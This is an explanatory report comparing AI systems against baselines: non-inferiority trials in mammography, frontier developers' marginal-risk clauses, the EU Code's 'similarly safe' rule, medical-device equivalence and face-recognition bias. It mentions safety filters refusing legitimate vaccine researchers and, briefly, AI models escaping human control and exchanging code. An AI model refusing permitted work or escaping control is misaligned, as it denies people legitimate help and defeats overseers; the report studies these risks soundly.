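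The trial also passed only narrowly. It would have failed if the AI group had had 84 interval cancers instead of 82 among 53,000 women. In that case, a standard approximation, which reproduces the published interval, puts the upper end at 1.21. With so few interval cancers, the AI group needed about 11% fewer than the other group to pass. If the two processes were equally good, the trial would have had only about a one in four chance of passing.

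The estimate still favours the AI process, which found 76 more cancers at screening. But a health service should look at the interval itself, because "non-inferior" doesn't show how near the limit was. The result also applies only to one AI system, used with experienced radiologists in one country, and doesn't show that the system could read mammograms alone.

Whether a 20% margin is reasonable depends on values. At the normal rate of interval cancers, it would allow about 35 more per 100,000 women. Some health services might accept that risk because they are short of radiologists and would otherwise screen fewer women, but others might not.

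Non-inferiority trials have two further weaknesses. Careless work makes the candidate more likely to pass, because the groups' results become more alike if radiologists ignore the AI system or staff mix up the groups. Losses can also compound over successive trials. If a hospital accepts a process that leads to up to 20% more interval cancers, and then compares the next version with that process, three rounds could leave it with 73% more interval cancers than it started with. The hospital can prevent this by comparing every new version with the original comparator, or with a better one.

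### Comparing without right answers

In Sweden, later diagnoses show which women had cancer, but many other decisions never get such a check. If a government office rejects a company's bid for a contract, nobody finds out how well that company would have done the work. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) discuss an AI system that helps a government evaluate such bids in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They point out that AI systems often replace human processes that nobody formally certified, so even the human process's error rate is unknown.

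MARIA, a framework that researchers at the Australian science agency CSIRO published in 2025, is meant for this situation. Its name comes from "marginal risk assessment". It compares the new process with the old one on predictability (how stable their results are), capability, and what happens when the two interact, for instance in a simulated game.

Predictability is the easiest of these to measure. In the tender case, the two inconsistency rates are 2.8% and 3.0%. An inconsistent process is unfair to some bidders, since the same bid can succeed on one occasion and fail on another. But a rule that always chose the cheapest bid would have an inconsistency rate of zero, even if its choices were bad.

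Agreement between the AI system and human reviewers has the same weakness. Suppose reviewers decide whether each of 100 bids meets the requirements, and they are right about 90. The AI system agrees with them on 90 bids. If the reviewers were wrong about the ten bids on which the system disagrees, the system is right about all 100. If they were right about those ten, the system is right about only 80. A system that always agreed with them would repeat all ten of their mistakes, which is a real danger if its developers trained it on past decisions.

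The difference between 2.8% and 3.0% is also too small to interpret without an interval. If each rate came from 1,000 decisions, there would be 28 inconsistent decisions against 30, and the 95% interval for the difference would run from 1.7 percentage points in favour of the process with the lower rate to 1.3 points against it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.2 points, the government would need about 110,000 decisions from each process.

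A non-inferiority test would be more sensible. If both processes are inconsistent about 3% of the time, around 4,600 decisions from each give an 80% chance of showing that the AI process is at most one percentage point worse. More decisions are needed if several concern the same tender. The test would also have to start again when the supplier changes the underlying model. Lee and colleagues note that such changes can be outside the control of the organisation using the system.

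A government can compare the accuracy of an AI system and human reviewers by having both assess the same bids. Cases on which they agree can't make one more accurate than the other, so independent experts only need to examine the disagreements, without knowing which answer came from the system. Suppose the two disagree on ten of 100 bids and the experts side with the system on seven. If the experts are right, the system got four more bids right than the reviewers did. Ten disagreements are too few to show which is more accurate in general, because the 95% confidence interval for the share the system gets right runs from 35% to 93%. With 70 out of 100 disagreements, the interval would run from 60% to 79%, entirely above half, and the system would be ahead.

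This method can't find mistakes that both processes make. To look for those, the government can add test bids with planted faults, such as a missing safety certificate or a price that doesn't add up, and count how many each process catches.

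## Comparing a system with other AI systems

A hospital that uses a scan reader with a 4% error rate can reduce its errors by switching to a rival product with a 3% error rate. This comparison is simple because one product replaces the other.

Companies that develop frontier models also compare them with their rivals' models, but to judge how strong their own safeguards need to be. The new model doesn't replace the rival's, so if both help people make biological weapons, two such models are available.

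Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Their nearest parallel is from biology. If several laboratories already work with a virus, the added risk from one more may seem fairly low. But those laboratories work under much stricter oversight than AI companies do.

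### Baselines from before and after modern AI

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) describes two baselines that developers use. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available.

Suppose 10% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task with only a search engine, 30% can do it with a model that anyone can download, and 33% can do it with a company's new model. The new model's success rate is 23 percentage points above the pre-AI baseline (the search engine) and 3 points above the post-AI baseline (the downloadable model). Withholding the new model today would prevent roughly the 3-point increase. The 23-point increase measures how much danger AI has added altogether.

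A post-AI baseline can rise with each release. If companies may release any model that is at most 10% riskier than the riskiest one available, ten releases can raise the risk to 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰) without any company breaking the rule. A company can also reach a model 50% riskier than today's riskiest through five releases, each about 8.5% riskier than the last. With a fixed baseline and a limit of 50% above it, the fifth 10% increase would exceed the limit.

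Alaga and Chen warn that each model can look safe enough while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. They found that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and they recommend that developers state their baseline clearly and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes too high. Williams and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has also warned of "risk creep".

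A pre-AI baseline also becomes harder to measure over time, because few volunteers will remember how to do research without AI. It can also lead a developer to withhold a useful model that adds almost no danger beyond that of models people can already download. A developer should therefore report results against both the pre-AI and post-AI baselines. It can use the post-AI figure to judge what its own restrictions would achieve, and the pre-AI figure to judge whether the total danger from AI has become too high.

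### The companies' clauses in 2025

Williams and colleagues collected the passages in which six companies' safety frameworks refer, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models:

| Company | Role of other companies' models |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic** (May 2025) | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones. |
| **OpenAI** (April 2025) | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a system with high or critical capability without comparable ones. |
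| **Google DeepMind** (September 2025) | It might recommend less security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security. |
| **Meta** (February 2025) | A model is critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. |
| **Microsoft** (February 2025) | It considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download. |
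| **Amazon** (February 2025) | It considers whether a model provides substantial help beyond public research and existing tools, which may include other models. |

The clauses differ in strength. Microsoft and Amazon use other tools to measure how dangerous a model is, which needn't lead to weaker safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI explicitly allowed themselves to lower their safeguards, and only they gave much justification. Anthropic's justification was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

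OpenAI attached the most conditions. It would first have to confirm rigorously that another developer had released such a system. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism when OpenAI announced it.

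A requirement to keep safeguards stronger than a rival's is a weak limit if the rival's safeguards are very poor. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 80%. OpenAI could lower its own to 81% and still meet this condition, while letting through 19 times as many dangerous requests as before. The condition about overall risk would have to prevent such a reduction.

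Meta's definition has a different flaw. If two companies release models on the same day, and either model would be enough for an attack, an attacker without one "particular model" could use the other. Neither model would therefore count as critical, even though the two companies together have made the attack possible.

### What changed in 2026

Anthropic has changed its policy the most. In 2023 it reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. It adopted the broader clause in October 2024. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, until some time after that, Anthropic was also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

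Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list includes keeping or improving its current protections against the production of known types of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the second list unless others do too. The policy no longer contains the clause about lowering required safeguards or the broader promise to which that clause was an exception.

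Anthropic has added rules for using marginal risk as an argument. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is relatively low, it must report:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how this comparison affected its risk assessment
- what benefits it expects from going ahead
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

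The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve these risk reports. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. This makes it harder for Anthropic to use the marginal-risk argument quietly, although none of the approvers is a regulator.

Anthropic also committed to delaying development or deployment in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research to a very high degree. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will not go ahead until it reduces risk overall by at least as much as they do.

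The second commitment does not apply if even one competitor is careless, or is so secretive that Anthropic cannot obtain strong evidence that it is careful. Suppose there are five careful competitors, and Anthropic has a 90% chance of obtaining strong evidence about each. If these chances are independent, Anthropic has only a 59% chance of obtaining it about all five. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but has not promised to do so.

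OpenAI has changed less. In May 2026 it published a second document, a governance framework that covers legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework, which contains the 2025 clause, "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, allows the company to consider other public models when deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the framework treats the risk added by Google's release as probably low. Google may also accept security that matches what other companies apply to similar models.

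Google and Anthropic also use older baselines. Google's capability levels for misuse are based on the harm a model adds to a world "without generative AI". Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons is set relative to a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. A rival's release therefore can't make a model look less capable under these definitions, but it can still affect how the companies respond to that capability.

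### Does the total risk stay the same?

A company that wants to relax its safeguards because of a rival has to show that the rival's model is dangerous, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that the total risk would not rise much. Williams and colleagues find serious difficulties with all three, and note that the companies' frameworks don't explain how they would handle these problems.

Companies struggle to judge even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections because it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It knows far less about a competitor's model and may have to rely on published test results and press releases.

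Safeguards are even harder to compare from outside. A tester who gets a dangerous answer from a rival's model can't tell whether the rival would have noticed a real attacker, closed the account and called the police. Companies also keep some of their safeguards secret so that attackers can't work around them. If a company has an 80% chance of being right at each of the three steps, and the errors are independent, it has only a 51% chance of being right at all three. Since weaker safeguards are cheaper, it will probably also tend to err in its own favour.

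These difficulties are much smaller when the rival's model is free to download. Anyone can test it, and its developer can't monitor what people do with their own copies. Companies can also test each other's models by agreement, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025.

Even a correct comparison doesn't show whether the total risk would rise. For deliberate misuse, the total risk stays the same only if attackers know about the more dangerous model and can easily switch to it. Suppose 100 people want help with a biological weapon. Thirty go straight to the rival's model, which helps them, and 70 try the company's better-known model, which refuses. If all 70 then switch to the rival's model, the company's safeguards don't reduce the number of people who get help. If 90% of them switch, 93 people get help instead of 100. If half switch, 65 do.

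Attackers must also gain nothing from having both models, a condition that Williams and colleagues consider unlikely to hold. Suppose an attack has two stages. The rival's model gets a user through the first stage 80% of the time and the second 10% of the time, and the company's model has the reverse success rates. Each model alone gives the user an 8% chance of completing both stages, but using the better model for each stage gives a 64% chance. The models could therefore look equally capable on average and still be much more dangerous together.

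The argument is weakest for accidents, because people don't seek out the model that is most likely to harm them. Suppose a company's chatbot gives dangerous health advice in one of every million conversations, and a rival's chatbot does so in 10 of every million. The company has 100 million conversations a day and the rival has 10 million, so each chatbot gives dangerous advice 100 times a day. If the company lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, the daily total rises from 200 to 1,100.

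The same applies to a model that might escape human control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping, adding a second model with the same risk almost doubles the probability that at least one will escape. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models could make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

Google's framework partly reflects this difference. It lists other companies' models among the factors to consider for the risk of misuse, but not among those for judging safeguards against misaligned models and automated AI research.

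The argument is strongest for deliberate misuse when an equally capable model is well known, easy to use and free to download. Even then, it supports relaxing only the safeguards against that misuse. A company that stops blocking questions about a known virus because a downloadable model answers them still has the same reason to protect users who mention suicide.

### When everyone's share is small

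Suppose three developers each independently have an 80% chance of causing a disaster. The probability that at least one does is 99.2% (1 − 0.2³). If one developer stops, the probability falls to 96% (1 − 0.2²). Each developer can therefore truthfully say that its marginal risk is only 3.2 percentage points.

The three shares add up to 9.6 percentage points, although the total risk is 99.2%. Most of the risk isn't attributed to any developer because it would remain if any one of them stopped, and would disappear only if they all did.

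With *n* developers who each have a probability *p* of causing a disaster, one developer's marginal share is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. If the three developers in the example had a 1% risk each, the share would be 0.98 percentage points, nearly all of the developer's own risk. With independent risks and only a few developers, competitors make a developer's share much smaller than its own risk only when they are already very dangerous. A company that relies on this argument should tell the public and the government so.

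The risks may also be correlated, since the companies use similar methods. If there is a 50% chance that a shared method is unsafe, and that every model built with it therefore causes a disaster, each developer's marginal share of the risk is zero because the other models would cause a disaster anyway. The total risk is still 50%, and to reduce it the developers or a regulator would have to act on all the models at once.

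Courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who falls ill after being exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the illness. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some jurisdictions still hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for an illness they caused together. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar claims, especially if they recognise a risk, introduce safeguards and later weaken them because a competitor has none.

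### The case for comparing with rivals

Absolute risk is hard to estimate, which is a good reason to compare a system with other models. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measures differences in risk for a similar reason, but its framework is for an AI system that replaces an existing process. When a system and the model it is compared with both stay in use, a small difference in risk between them doesn't show that the total risk has stayed the same.

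Safeguards also obstruct some legitimate research. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses will sometimes refuse a vaccine researcher. If every attacker can easily get the same help elsewhere, these refusals hinder research without protecting anyone. But in the example with 100 would-be attackers, keeping the safeguards when 90% switch to another system still stops seven people from getting help with a biological weapon, which could justify a great deal of inconvenience to researchers.

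Anthropic argues that a careful developer could make the world less safe by pausing while others carried on. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

This is a stronger argument against a long pause than against ordinary safeguards. A company could lose its place at the frontier by not training models for two years, but probably not by keeping its biological filters. Williams and colleagues point out that a good safety record can also attract customers and employees. Anthropic's policy is consistent with this distinction between pauses and safeguards, since it keeps present protections unconditional and makes delays depend on competitors.

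The argument also depends on how rivals respond. If every company waits for the others to adopt better safeguards, they can all end up with weak ones, even though each would prefer that everyone had strong ones. A regulator can solve this problem by imposing the same requirement on every company. Until then, an outside body should check any company's claim that its own safeguards are unnecessary because a rival's are weak, since the company benefits if the claim is accepted.

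### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out a more careful way to compare one model with another. Companies that sign the Code can follow it to show that they meet some of their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code reduces some of these duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company makes the comparison separately for each type of severe risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

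The reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report on it.
- The company knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models and for models on which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the parameters.
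- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more:

- The company does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on all relevant up-to-date benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk. The company may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
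- There are no known differences that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

A company must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

A model that qualifies doesn't need evaluations by independent outside experts for that risk. The company also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release or publish a summary of its safety report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company doesn't have to update that report every six months either. The company still has to assess the risks itself, report serious incidents, and explain to the AI Office how the model meets the conditions.

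The main difference from the companies' clauses is that the reference model has to be acceptably safe. A rival's reckless release therefore gives a company no reason to do less about safety. The condition about knowledge also rules out most comparisons with rivals' closed models, so companies will mostly compare new models with their own earlier ones.

The benchmark condition is stricter than it appears. If the new model is exactly as capable as the reference, and the company runs five benchmarks with independent random errors, the new model has only about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of scoring no higher than the reference on all five. Most equally capable models will therefore need the allowance for error, but if the company interprets it generously, more capable models will qualify too. For example, on a benchmark with 200 questions, where both models get about half right, the difference between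 their scores has a margin of error of almost 10 percentage points.

A more serious weakness is that the rule refers only to "known" differences. It exempts the model from independent evaluation, but independent evaluators may well be the ones who would find a difference the company has missed. The AI Office could reduce this problem by sending outside experts to test a random sample of exempted models.

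Small increases in capability could also accumulate. Appendix 2 of the Code doesn't prevent a similarly safe model that meets the conditions from becoming the reference for a later one. If each model is 3% more capable than its predecessor and the company treats each increase as minor, the fifth successor will be 16% more capable than the original. The company must still judge each model's risk acceptable, which provides some protection. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do everything the newer model was exempt from.

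The Code has a looser rule for cybersecurity. A company doesn't have to meet the security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, even if the downloadable model is unsafe. This is a post-AI baseline, but it is easier to defend here than in most cases, because a thief who can steal a model can also download a better one. The stolen model could still be better at one dangerous task, so the company should compare the relevant abilities as well as the overall level.

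### Medical devices and chains of equivalence

American regulators have judged medical devices by their similarity to existing ones for much longer. Under the 510(k) route, the FDA clears a device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technology may differ if this raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and if the maker shows that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The great majority of AI medical devices on the US market were cleared this way.

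The route saves time and money because a company doesn't have to prove again what regulators already know about a type of device. But it works only if there is a suitable device to compare with. IDx-DR had no predicate, so the FDA authorised it through a separate route for new types of device. Later systems that screen for the same disease can use it as their predicate.

If the FDA allowed each new system a sensitivity two percentage points below its predecessor's, small losses could add up, as they can over successive non-inferiority trials. IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87%, so its sixth successor could have a sensitivity of 75%, the level that IDx-DR's own trial had to show it exceeded.

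Equivalence can also hide a change in design. The FDA judged DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, equivalent to earlier implants and cleared it without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it worldwide in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. Implants and software fail in different ways, but an AI developer can likewise replace the model inside a product while keeping the product's intended use the same.

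Recalling a predicate device doesn't automatically cancel the clearance of devices that relied on it, whereas the EU's Code requires a company to reconsider a model if its reference model loses its status. The FDA can limit the drift by attaching conditions to a whole type of device, as it did for systems like IDx-DR. It could go further and set a minimum sensitivity for the type, say 80%, that every new system would have to reach, however closely it resembled the last one.

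## Using a group's average to judge one system

In the opening example, a health ministry barred every AI scan reader because the average product got 8% of scans wrong, so a hospital lost one that got only 3% wrong. If the ministry reasoned that each product must get about 8% of scans wrong, it committed the ecological fallacy, which means drawing a conclusion about one member of a group from a figure for the whole group.

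Comparing averages can also mislead, because an average can hide one bad product among many good ones. Suppose one group has five products that read scans. Four err on 2% of scans and the fifth errs on 17%, so the group's average is 5%. In a second group, all five products err on 4%. The second group has the better average, but if a hospital picks one product at random from each group, the one from the first group will be better four times out of five.

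A relationship that holds across groups can even be reversed among individuals. In 1950 the sociologist William Robinson showed that American states with more immigrants had lower illiteracy rates, although immigrants were more likely than other Americans to be illiterate. Immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate. Similarly, hospitals that use a lot of AI could make more diagnostic errors than others because they take the hardest cases, even if AI prevents errors at each of these hospitals.

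An average is still evidence when little else is known. If products of some kind fail 5% of the time on average, 5% is a sensible first guess for a new one, provided that it is typical of the group, which it may not be. Makers may withhold bad test results, so products without published results could be worse than average. But if buyers have already rejected the worst products, those still on sale could be better than average.

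### Partial pooling

Suppose the hospital tests a new product on 20 scans and finds no errors. Its observed error rate is 0%, but that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. The group average of 5% doesn't reflect the 20 scans. Partial pooling combines the test result with the group average by treating the average as if it came from extra scans.

That number depends on how much the members of the group differ. If the average failure rate is *m* and the standard deviation of the members' rates (a measure of their spread) is *s*, the number of extra trials is

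*k* = *m*(1 − *m*)/*s*² − 1

and the estimate for one system is

(*k* × *m* + failures) / (*k* + trials)

Statisticians call this a beta-binomial model. It uses a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to describe how failure rates vary within the group. The number of failures in a test follows a binomial distribution, as the number of heads does in a series of coin tosses.

If the group's average failure rate is 5% and the standard deviation across products is 3 percentage points, *k* is about 52, so the average counts as much as 52 trials with 2.6 failures. After 20 trials without a failure, the system's estimated failure rate is 2.6/72, or 3.6%. If the products are more alike, with a standard deviation of 1 point, *k* rises to 474 and the same 20 trials lower the estimate only to 4.8%.

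| Test results for the system itself | Estimate if the spread is 3 points | Estimate if the spread is 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| No failures in 20 trials | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| 2 failures in 200 | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| 20 failures in 2,000 | 1.1% | 1.8% |

The weight given to the group's average therefore depends on how alike the members are and how much the one system has been tested. After 200 trials, the average gets 21% of the weight in the estimate with the wider spread and 70% with the narrower one.

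A regulator needs the spread of the true failure rates. Measured rates vary more because of chance. If testers run 100 trials on each product, a true spread of 3 points will appear as 3.7. A regulator who uses the larger figure will count the average as 34 extra trials instead of 52. An average published without a spread can't be used this way.

A pooled estimate is also not a safe upper limit on a system's failure rate. After 2 failures in 200 trials, with a spread of 3 points, the estimate is 1.8%, and the chance that the true rate is below 1% is only about 15%. A hospital with a 1% limit would need more tests.

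Pooling can also make a bad system look better. A product that fails 20 times in 200 trials has a measured failure rate of 10%, but if the spread across the group is 1 point, the pooled estimate is only 6.5%. A result so far from the rest of the group suggests that the product has a fault the others lack. The regulator should then judge it by its own tests instead of pooling it with the group.

### The reference-class problem

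Every system belongs to many groups with different averages. A new scan reader might belong to three groups: all scan readers (5% average error rate), its maker's earlier products (2%) and products that small hospitals use (9%). All three averages can be correct, yet each gives a different first guess at the new system's error rate. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

There is no formula for choosing the right group, but its members should share whatever causes the failures. If old scanners cause most errors, grouping systems by the type of hospital that uses them is better than grouping them by maker. A narrower group usually has more similar members, but fewer of them. A company's two earlier products are weak evidence about its third, so an evaluator might use partial pooling again and pull the company's average towards the average for all scan readers. The evaluator should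 choose the group before looking at the averages, since someone who chooses afterwards can justify almost any answer.

The choice of group matters less as a system is tested more. Suppose one group has an average failure rate of 2% and another has an average of 9%, each with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If a system fails 2 of 200 trials, its estimated failure rate is 1.1% when starting from the first group's average and 3.5% when starting from the second's. If it fails 20 of 2,000 trials, the estimates are 1.0% and 1.3%.

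### Face recognition and NIST's 2019 study

Face recognition is a good test of these ideas because researchers have measured hundreds of algorithms. The software scores how similar two photos are and reports a match, meaning that both show the same person, if the score reaches the match setting, a minimum chosen by the operator. A false positive is a match between photos of two different people, and a false negative is a missed match between two photos of the same person. A phone compares its user with one stored face, while the police may search millions of stored faces.

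*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) measured how these errors differ between groups of people. Its authors, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people from American police, visa, immigration and border records.

False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On good-quality photos, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. They were two to five times as high for women as for men, and higher for children and the elderly. False negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three, and depended more on the algorithm and photo quality.

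There were important exceptions. Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. The French company Idemia and a few other developers submitted search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between groups. A buyer who knows only that a product recognises faces should therefore expect more false positives for East Asians, but has much less reason to after learning that the product comes from China.

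Grother and colleagues declined to average their results across algorithms, likening this to averaging the temperatures in Montreal and Miami. Because most organisations use a single algorithm, the researchers advised system owners to "know their algorithm" and, ideally, to test it on their own photos.

This is good advice for anyone whose algorithm NIST has tested, since the study came with more than 1,200 pages of charts for individual algorithms. The group's average is still of some use when an algorithm is untested. A police force offered such an algorithm should expect it to have unequal error rates, because most algorithms do. But algorithms differ so much that even a modest test should outweigh this expectation.

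### How critics and sellers used the general figures

Critics and sellers of face recognition have both made claims about the technology as a whole, and the critics used the wrong reference class. Grother and colleagues complained that critics widely cited two studies with poor results for Black women that had tested software that guesses a person's sex, which works differently from software that recognises faces.

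The Security Industry Association (2020), which represents sellers, took NIST's study as confirmation that face recognition performs "far more effectively" across racial groups than widely reported. That may be true of the leading products, but neither this claim nor the claim that face recognition is biased shows how well a particular product performs across those groups.

One of the association's better arguments, in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, is that NIST tests any algorithm a developer submits, including early prototypes, and that weak ones are less likely to reach the market. If so, an average over everything NIST tested would make the products in use look worse than they are. But a weak algorithm can still end up in an important system.

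The association also points out that the error rates are tiny. In one example, the false match rate was 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for white men. A 0.1% rate may be acceptable for unlocking a phone, but many search algorithms compare a face with every photo in the database. If a database holds 1,000 photos of people from the same group and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 63% at a 0.1% rate and about 10% at a 0.01% rate. Operators use stricter match settings for searches to avoid false matches, but a stricter setting doesn't necessarily make the groups' error rates equal.

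A single false match can do great harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 that involved face recognition errors. These cases are a strong reason for safeguards, but calculating an algorithm's failure rate from them would also require the number of searches police ran with it.

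A maker whose own system tests well doesn't need to cite the group's average. Idemia, for example, announced that one of its algorithms was the fairest of the 100 most accurate in a NIST test, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. That result is the right kind of evidence, but only for someone buying the version that was tested.

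### NIST's current results

For one-to-one comparisons, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now lists each algorithm's lowest and highest false match rates, and the ratio between them, across groups defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes.

For searches, NIST sets each algorithm so that it returns a false match for 0.2% of Eastern European women who are not in the database. At that setting, one algorithm's false positive rate for East Asian women is about 200 times as high, or roughly 40%. Another algorithm keeps every group's rate at or below 0.6%, three times the rate for Eastern European women. These examples come from NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (updated December 2025).

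Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the database, which holds 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women and so gives more opportunities for a false match. The same algorithm would have different rates with another database, so even figures for the right algorithm are only a guide to how it will perform for a particular police force.

In *Face Recognition*, a June talk, Grother (2026) showed that one algorithm's false match rate can differ greatly between demographic groups at a single match setting. The algorithm wrongly matched about one in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, but only one in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35. Grother still advised users to know their algorithm, and warned of the risk of keeping old algorithms in service.

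### The British police tests

British police were using an old version of facial recognition software to search for suspects among more than 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, tested the software, version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID. Cognitec had released this version in 2020 and updated the product several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

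The laboratory measured how often a search for somebody who was not in the database still returned a match. At the lower match setting, the rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database. For Black women the rate was 9.9%, according to CaraComp's *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026).

An average over everybody would have hidden this disparity. If 80% of such searches were for white people, 10% for Asian people and 10% for Black people, the overall false positive rate would be about 1%, but Black people would account for a tenth of the searches and more than half of the false positives.

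The match setting has a large effect on the imbalance between groups. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reported that in the laboratory's earlier test of the Metropolitan Police's live face recognition, which uses an NEC algorithm, the imbalance was statistically significant only at lower settings. NIST recommends choosing the setting for whichever group has the highest false positive rate.

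But a stricter setting also misses more genuine matches. British forces successfully lobbied to use a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects (Wilding and Boffey, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*). A shorter list of suspects is not necessarily worse, because some of the people left off it are innocent. The police would need the false positive and false negative rates for each group at each setting to judge the trade-off.

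Some police searches use no minimum score and return a fixed number of the most similar faces, such as the top 50. If the suspect isn't in the database, all 50 are wrong, whatever group the suspect belongs to, and the officers who review them have to reject every one. Police inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead, not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026). A failure rate for the system therefore has to cover the algorithm, its match setting, the database and the people who act on the results.

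Britain's Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC) criticised the police for using the Cognitec software without adequate safeguards, but noted that the findings applied only to this algorithm. That is correct, so the findings can't clear the other algorithms either, though they are a good reason to test them.

The laboratory also tested an Idemia algorithm, which the government intends to use in a new national matching service (Home Office, *Summary*, 2025). Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reported the Home Office's statement that the replacement it had bought had "no statistically significant bias". This fits NIST's 2019 result for an earlier Idemia algorithm. As with the MASAI trial, the police should look at the confidence interval for each group as well as the finding of no significant bias.

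### When a group average can justify a provisional restriction

Police forces have also handled group figures well. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police knew from NIST's results that their algorithm performed well, but still had it tested in operational conditions (Science & Technology in Policing, *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, 2023). According to Biometric Update, Essex Police paused live face recognition after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, and evaluations of the algorithm followed. Pausing a system limits the harm it can do while its performance is being evaluated.

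A regulator could pause an untested system because of its group's record, but the group's average alone is not enough to decide. Suppose the limit is a 3% failure rate and the group averages 5%. If failure rates within the group have a spread of 3 percentage points, about 28% of the systems would meet the limit, and banning the whole group would keep out many good ones. If the spread is 1 point, only about 1% would meet it.

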